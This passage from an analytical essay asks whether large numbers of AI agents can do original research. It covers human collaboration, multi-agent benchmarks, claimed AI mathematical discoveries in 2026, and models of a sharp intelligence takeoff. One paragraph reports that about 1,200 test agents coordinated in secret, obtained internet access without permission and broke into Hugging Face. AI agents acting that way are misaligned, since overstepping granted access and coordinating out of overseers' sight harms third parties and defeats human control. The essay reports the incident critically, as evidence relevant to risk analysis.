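The participants took the 4,694 simplest laws and settled all 22,028,942 questions of this kind between September 2024 and April 2025. Polymath had relied on human moderators to review contributions and fit them together, but no moderator could review 22 million. Contributors instead wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so strangers could contribute without anyone having to trust them. Automated provers did most of the proving, and logical shortcuts reduced about eight million true implications to 10,657 that needed a direct proof. But perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate special constructions. The hardest took several months, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines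 long.

This was already a joint effort of people and machines, much like the mixed society that Evans and colleagues describe. People will have automated provers and AI assistants too, so a future machine would have to outdo people who use them.

### Large teams, small teams and group intelligence

Published research also suggests that collaboration helps. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and papers by teams were cited more often than papers by lone authors. Citations are a rough guide to insight, though, and teams often have more money and equipment, which may explain part of their advantage.

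A larger team isn't better for every purpose. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved from smaller teams to larger ones, so it probably doesn't come only from different kinds of scientist choosing different teams.

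A company with a million AI researchers could run them as 300,000 teams of about three rather than as one team, if it had some way to tell which teams had found something.

Good organization may matter as much as the members' ability, though psychologists disagree about its importance. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor had little to do with the members' average intelligence or the cleverest member's intelligence. Groups did better if members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking more evenly.

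Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta later found that individual intelligence predicted most of a group's performance, and other critics questioned whether the single factor exists. Woolley and her colleagues responded in 2021 with a combined analysis of 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did. Because this analysis came from the team that first reported the factor, the factor is still less certain than its fame suggests.

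### Why groups lose part of what their members know

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten people form 45 pairs, but five thousand form about 12.5 million, so they can't all talk to each other.

Organizations get around this with hierarchies. If everyone in a group of 5,000 except the head has one manager, there are only 4,999 reporting lines. But one department's knowledge then reaches another only as a summary, often a summary of a summary. Because no one knows everything the group knows, a connection between two departments' findings can go unnoticed, as the one between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome did.

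Some work also has to be done in sequence. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction *f* of a job can be shared among *n* workers, they finish it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one worker would. If 95% of a project can be shared, ten workers finish it about 7 times as fast and a million only about 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% takes just as long. Extra workers can still take on a larger problem in the same time, which is often why people add them.

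### What changes when the members are copies

Training a scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning, but a company can copy a trained model in the time it takes to copy a file. An improvement to the model can reach every copy the same day, whereas a good idea may take years to spread through a human profession. Sotala adds that copies may misunderstand each other less because they use concepts in the same way, that they can exchange far more information than people can read or hear, and that if they share a goal, they needn't guard against members who let others do the work.

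Even if agents communicate quickly, the number of pairs among them grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Twenty million agents would form 200 trillion pairs. If each wrote one 500-token page a day for all the others, every agent would have to read ten billion tokens a day. Copies would still need summaries and some division of labour, though they might manage with fewer layers of organisation than people do.

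The advantage of shared goals also depends on the copies having the goals their developer intended. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The group was about six times the size of the largest Polymath project that Gargiulo and colleagues studied. The incident is alarming evidence that large numbers of agents can organize themselves, but we can't tell from it whether they can work together productively on a scientific problem.

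Copies share their blind spots as well as their knowledge. A theorem about people by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) shows how this can hold a group back. In their model, each problem solver uses particular methods to improve a solution and gets stuck when none of them improves it further. Hong and Page assume that no solver always reaches the best solution alone, but that wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver can go on. They then compare two equally large groups drawn from a vast pool, one chosen at random and the other made up of the best individual solvers. The random group almost surely contains every kind of solver, so somebody can always continue until the group reaches the best solution. The group of top performers consists of copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places.

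The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem, popularly summarized as "diversity trumps ability", is close to trivial because its assumptions guarantee that the random group succeeds and that the "best" group is a set of clones. She also found a mistake in the theorem's statement and argued that the accompanying simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not of diversity. Defenders replied that the mistake is easy to repair and that a simple theorem can still clarify when diversity helps. Patrick Grim and colleagues later ran simulations in which the result depended on the problem. Groups of the best performers won when similar solutions had similar values, so that skill on one part of the problem carried over to the rest.

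Thompson's objection is strong against using the theorem to choose a committee, because the ten best mathematicians would not be ten copies of one person. Copies of a language model, however, really are clones, even if their answers vary a little. A thousand able people might therefore get past an obstacle that stops a million copies of an abler machine.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents often score better than one agent, but they also tend to use more computing power, so a fair test has to hold that constant. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required linking several facts. The teams included agents working in sequence, agents with different roles, such as solver and sceptic, and pairs that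 debated.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average across four models and two sets of questions, while the debaters, the best kind of team, were right 38.8% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the best team were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better than the single agent at the lowest limit, 100 tokens, but this limit left too little room for useful reasoning.

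Tran and Kiela explain why a team might have no advantage. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* all the material available to one agent and *M* the messages that a team's members write from that material. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. This is the same loss that a hierarchy of people suffers. But the inequality favours a single agent only if that agent can take in all the material and make full use of it. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the material with random ones, a team working in sequence did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences, on the other hand, never put the team ahead.

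The two approaches also succeeded on different questions. In one comparison with 1,175 questions, the single agent got 389 right and the sequential team 337, but at least one of them was right on 461. Running both and always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised the score from the single agent's 33% to 39%.

Results vary far more on tasks where agents use tools and react to what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and organization. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, while the single agent scored 34.9%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and every kind of team did worse, with the worst scoring 17.0%.

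Much of this contrast comes from the nature of the work. Different financial analysts can read company filings and news reports at the same time, then combine their findings. To build a wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used up their budget discussing a job that one of them could have finished in three steps.

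Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Errors spread most in teams where nobody checked the members' work. In those teams, the program joined the members' outputs without comparing them, so this result is weak evidence about teams that vote or check each other. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps, which is a looser standard than matching tokens.

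The two studies give a reason to doubt that many agents are automatically cleverer than one agent with the same computing power. But they used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and every task was small enough for one agent to attempt. Human collaborations are most useful on projects too large for one person to finish or even understand. The experiments don't show how a million agents would fare on a problem that takes a thousand people ten years.

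### Estimating the size of an AI workforce

A machine needn't be a more efficient collaborator than people if there is enough of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's chips could replace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Dividing gives

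10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or twenty million researchers. If a day's work takes ten times as many tokens, the figure falls to two million, and if it takes a tenth as many, it rises to two hundred million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

This estimate describes what would be possible if the models were experts and cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts all of the computing power that OpenAI uses to run models, though a business with paying customers would not want to give most of that to research. The least certain figure is probably the number of tokens in a day's work. A model that spends eight hours on a task hasn't necessarily done what a good researcher does in eight hours, and harder research may need much longer chains of thought or many failed attempts.

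Chan and colleagues acknowledge that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work or be unable to divide the most valuable work between them. But even if 99% of the two million in the low estimate achieved nothing, the other 20,000 would outnumber the research staff of any leading AI company.

A shortage of ability would be harder to make up with numbers. Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

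## Whether machines have already had insights that no person had

A chatbot that can discuss more subjects than any person may still only repeat what somebody already knew. During 2026, AI companies announced hundreds of results that they described as discoveries, and the evidence for them varies a great deal. A claimed insight counts as one that no person had if it passes four tests:

- It was new, in that nobody had already worked it out.
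- It was correct, and people outside the company checked it.
- The machine supplied the key idea.
- No specialist would plainly have found it with modest effort.

Company announcements rarely contain enough information to apply all four. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats several complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

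### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics is the easiest field to judge because software can check a proof, as Lean did for the Equational Theories Project. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

A model could still get a worthless proof past a careless check. It might prove an easier statement that resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the conjecture itself. Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. It starts from a trusted copy of the statement, checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

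People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Confirming the match can be hard. In one project, an AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements based on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that those nine results unambiguously settled. In another problem, "density" could mean three things. The agent had disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third case is still open.

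### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He had misread the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website cataloguing the problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

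This claim fails the test of novelty, so the other tests hardly matter. The model contributed a fast search through scattered literature, which is useful. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis also began with a literature search, but Swanson drew a conclusion that none of the papers contained.

### Problems that specialists had failed to solve

A much stronger case came seven months later, in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one inch apart. Four dots at the corners of a one-inch square give four such pairs, while four dots that form two equilateral triangles with one-inch sides and a shared edge give five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only barely faster than the number of dots.

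Quanta Magazine reports that the model used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. TensorFeed (2026), a minor technology site, identifies the tool as class field towers, which come from number theory. If so, this is the best example so far of a machine joining distant fields. Mathematicians had written many papers about the conjecture, so it is unlikely that one of them would have settled it with modest effort. The evidence is weakest on where the key idea came from, because OpenAI disclosed little about how it ran the model.

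Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, and Bloom designed their test to remove that kind of doubt. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A person's solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models then made one attempt at each, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could consult an offline library of mathematics papers. Comparator checked the results.

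GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, failed.

One of the five results disproves a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if the set is large enough.

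Another result has a proof short enough to outline. A tree is a network without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every possible tree on *k* points. Put the points in every possible order, and in each order count the links from the first point to the others. If there are *m* links, the counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each link counts once from either end and each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders. The harder step is an argument by induction that if some tree on *k* points is missing, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. So

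2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain the tree.

The proof is short, but mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding it. Their failure is better evidence of the problem's difficulty than the proof's length. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about the proof's originality. They note that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody missed, and that experts will need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

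These solutions seem to come mostly from long searches, lasting between 5 and 84 hours each, in which Astra could test its proofs in Lean as it worked. But luck doesn't explain all of them, because Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. For each of those two problems, the successful attempts seem to include three different arguments. The five results are the cleanest evidence available on whether a machine can have a mathematical insight that no person had, and they suggest that it can.

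### Navier–Stokes and the origin of the key idea

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, meaning that its speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity.

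International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which ignore a fluid's internal friction. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. If a researcher's working day is equivalent to half a million tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, the agents did 260,000 days of work, or about a thousand working years. The proof suggests that thousands of agents can work together productively on a scientific problem, though nobody has reported what a single agent would have achieved with the same computing power.

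The result is probably correct, but it shows what a checker can leave unsettled. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

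The more serious dispute is about where the key idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year when they made a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarizes Buckmaster's complaint. The two had used AI tools extensively and put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from his sessions. OpenAI told him it hadn't looked up user data, but he got no answer about training. The company has since denied the allegations.

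Buckmaster and Alpöge's result concerned the Euler equations with an outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI accepts that they had it first. If his suspicion is right, the agents started from a promising human approach, but nobody has shown that a person already had the Navier–Stokes proof. Outsiders can't tell whether they did start there without a record of the training data. The claim therefore passes the test of difficulty much more clearly than the test of who had the idea.

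A later result on another Millennium problem can be traced more definitely to earlier human work. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. This is half of the prize problem, and the other half remains open. Five outside physicists accepted the proof in November after checking that its Lean statement matched the problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet published.

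The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the machine mainly did a lot of skilled work to carry out a plan that a person had already made. No specialist could have done that work with modest effort, but it is a different achievement from finding the plan.

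### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 sets of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result worth publishing on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot.

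Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this is between 1 and 20 million tokens. By Chan and colleagues' measure, that would equal two to forty days of a researcher's work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays that nearly all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, so most didn't need a huge search on any one problem. Their breadth came from trying thousands of problems quickly.

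OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). His guess seems sensible, and it leaves many correct new results even if dozens fail.

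Difficulty is harder to judge across so many problems, because a company can choose obscure questions that nobody has tried hard to answer. Bloom's list avoids this problem because he chose its 68 conjectures before the release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of them as solved, many by the proofs in OpenAI's release.

The most celebrated claim concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, implies that no zero has a real part greater than ½. The new result sets a weaker limit of ⅞, but previous methods had established no fixed limit below 1. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. However,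 The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the text and that the work didn't follow the procedure OpenAI used for most of the others. The editing was for readability, but the different procedure makes it harder to know how much guidance the model had.

In late November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture which implies that some easily defined mathematical expressions can't be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but no full review by mathematicians had appeared when Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) covered the announcements. It also reports that several of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of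 numbers. If experts confirm this, it would be evidence that the models are developing reusable methods as well as answering individual questions.

Insight can also mean asking the right question, which mathematicians often find harder than solving a problem. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which cites New Scientist, it was outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, who noticed in December that a proof by an OpenAI model about the limits of computer circuits also settles a harder problem than the one the model had been working on.

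### An enzyme system that two groups found

The claim from biology is so far much weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

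Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but had used Claude for three years and shared key results with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this work. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on users' transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company used his results.

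If Anthropic is right that Claude found the pattern independently, and Mestre's account is also right, the finding was new to the scientific literature, but at least one person already knew it. The analysis was also within human ability. Anthropic itself said that an experienced scientist might need weeks to months for this type of work, so the agents' advantage was speed.

Outsiders can look for the repeating pattern in the DNA, but when the dispute broke out nobody had established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

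### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

OpenAI's model failed on about nine of every ten problems before the October release, but this hardly mattered because a failed proof wastes some computing time, and where a Lean version exists, Lean rejects bad proofs. But if a machine proposed 4,000 hypotheses about disease and each took a laboratory six months to test, testing them all would take 2,000 laboratory-years, even if one in ten turned out to be true.

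An experiment's result is also less definite than the kernel's. When a treatment appears to fail, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the cells contaminated. Researchers often have to repeat the work before they believe a success or a failure. Companies train reasoning models on problems whose answers software can check, so a field that produces a few ambiguous results a year gives a model far less to learn from.

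Better judgement could make up for some of this. A machine that understood a disease well might need to test only ten hypotheses, and it could search existing data for patterns at full speed, as Claude did with the viral DNA. But success at proving theorems is only weak evidence of such judgement, because a machine can do well in mathematics with rather poor judgement and many attempts.

Mathematicians have also found that checking a proof is much quicker than understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A proof that people can't follow slows down those who want to build on the result, but it need not slow down another machine, which can use a checked theorem even if no person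 understands the proof.

The important difference between fields is how quickly and reliably people can test an idea, so not every field has to be as slow as medicine. A new algorithm or program is often closer to a proof than to a drug, because testing it may take minutes or hours. Much of AI research involves such tests, although some experiments need weeks on thousands of chips.

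## The case for a sharp takeoff

Many results in AI research are quick to test and feed back into the research. If an AI system finds a better way to train AI systems, that method can be used to train a more capable successor, whereas a new drug doesn't make a laboratory better at finding drugs. People who expect a sharp takeoff think this loop would speed up as it ran, taking AI from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it in months or less.

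### Good's argument in premises

Good's argument takes three sentences and leaves part of the reasoning unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. Slightly simplified, his version runs:

1. People will build a machine that is more intelligent than they are.
2. A machine that is more intelligent than its designer by some proportion can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same proportion.
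3. Each machine will do this unless something prevents it.
4. Enough of these steps lead to a machine far more intelligent than any person.
5. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be a superintelligence.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and each successor improves on its predecessor by another 10%. After 25 steps the machines are nearly eleven times as intelligent as the original designers, and after 50 steps about 117 times. Suppose instead that each gain is half the size of the one before, so 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", which is true in both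 cases, but his conclusion requires that the gains not shrink this quickly.

(Nobody has a scale on which one mind is 10% more intelligent than another, so these numbers only illustrate the logic.)

Premise 3 allows for a war, a decision by people to stop, or a machine with no interest in designing a successor. Chalmers also considered that skill at designing machines might grow without other abilities. A long series of improvements could then produce a superb AI researcher that was no better than people at medicine or politics.

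The premises don't specify how long a step takes. If each step took ten years, 25 of them would take 250 years, which is too slow to count as sharp. The case for a sharp takeoff therefore requires short steps as well as large gains.

### Returns on reinvested thought

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment: how much additional thought does an AI gain when it uses thought to improve its own program or get faster computers?

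He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows, and if it leads to fewer than one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

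Yudkowsky's reactor example shows that a small change in the return can turn a gentle process into a violent one, and that someone who only watched the reactor's past behaviour would not have predicted the change, though he didn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

Yudkowsky then described a range of possible returns. If performance rises only with the logarithm of effort, as it does in many search problems, self-improvement fizzles. An AI that invests a million units of thought might get back six, and adding those six to the next investment would raise the return only to about 6.000003. Returns close to those the world economy already gets on its discoveries would lead to faster but gradual growth, a view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Returns well above that would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers without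 waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky expected the high return, partly because our ancestors' intelligence seems to have risen substantially without each advance taking ten times as long as the one before. This is rather weak evidence, because the time natural selection took is a poor guide to how hard the same improvement would be for an engineer, and because we are looking back at the one lineage in which it worked. Yudkowsky called his own short version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

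Yudkowsky had a better argument, based on economic history. For thousands of years, people have reinvested the gains from farming, and later from science and computing, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. All past growth came from researchers whose brains stayed much the same. An AI that could improve its own thinking would add a feedback loop that has no precedent, so steady past growth is a poor guide to what would follow. This doesn't show that the loop would be strong, and he presented its strength as an open problem.

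He also pointed out that an intelligent system responds to obstacles. A heap of uranium won't push out the control rod that Fermi put in to stop the reaction, but a researcher short of computing power will look for experiments that need less of it, and a very able one may find them.

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the same contest as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

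Nick Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". While people do most of the research, effort grows about as fast as labs can hire and train researchers. Once the system does most of the research on improving itself, effort grows with the system's ability. If resistance stays constant and effort is proportional to ability, ability grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential only if resistance falls or effort rises more than in proportion to ability.

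Bostrom gave several reasons why resistance might be low around human level. Spare computers might already exist for a new program to run on, a machine that had just learned to read could absorb whole libraries, and a single missing insight might be holding back an otherwise ready system. Some of this slack is now gone, because language models have already been trained on much of what people have written, and AI companies run them on about as many chips as they can get. The ratio is still useful, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone measures the resistance.

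### The loop as an equation

Forethought, a research organization, has done much of the recent work on this. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, begins with an imaginary company that has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

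Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling needs more papers. Suppose the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18. Two researchers take three months to write the six, and then four researchers take four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half. The second doubling then takes one and a half months, and the third takes just over one month. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit within eight months of the start.

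As ideas get harder to find, progress can either slow down or speed up. It slows down if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, and speeds up if each needs fewer than twice as many.

Chan and colleagues write the general rule as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* (lambda) is how strongly research output rises when more labour works at the same time, and *β* (beta) is how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of improvement:

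(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Like Bostrom's ratio, this divides effort by resistance. Doubling the labour multiplies the effort by 2^*λ*, and doubling the software's quality multiplies the resistance by 2^*β*.

When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can recruit. Under full automation, *E* depends on *A*. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So *E* = *mA*, where *m* is a constant, and the rate of improvement becomes

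*m*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

This increases as *A* increases if *λ* is greater than *β*. Dividing *λ* by *β* gives *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if *r* is 1, and fades if *r* is below 1. In the imaginary company, *λ* is 1 because two researchers write twice as many papers as one. *r* is about 1.7 in the version that accelerates and about 0.6 in the version that slows down.

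Researchers can thus try to measure the proportionality thesis. Better software provides more labour but also uses up the easiest improvements, and *r* shows which effect is stronger.

### From today's pace to ten times faster

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each time the software doubles in quality, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

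Software improvements alone have recently halved the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months, so the researchers take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The pace has to double log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 times to become ten times faster, which requires 3.3/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings of the software. Rounding up to nine gives

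4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

When the pace is ten times today's, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. Nearly a year after full automation, progress is only a little over twice as fast as at the start, so an observer might conclude that nothing explosive was happening.

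If the same pattern continued, the software would become infinitely good after about 19 months, less than two months after the last row of the table. Something must interrupt the pattern before then, so the calculation is more believable for the early doublings than for the late ones.

The result also depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which *r* alone doesn't determine. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve, which is surprising because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Forethought's later simulation uses a *λ* of 0.6. If *r* stayed at about 1.4 but *λ* were 0.6, progress would still accelerate, but much less sharply, with each doubling taking 89% as long as the last. Reaching ten times today's pace would then take about three years and 20 doublings, which would make the software about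 a million times better.

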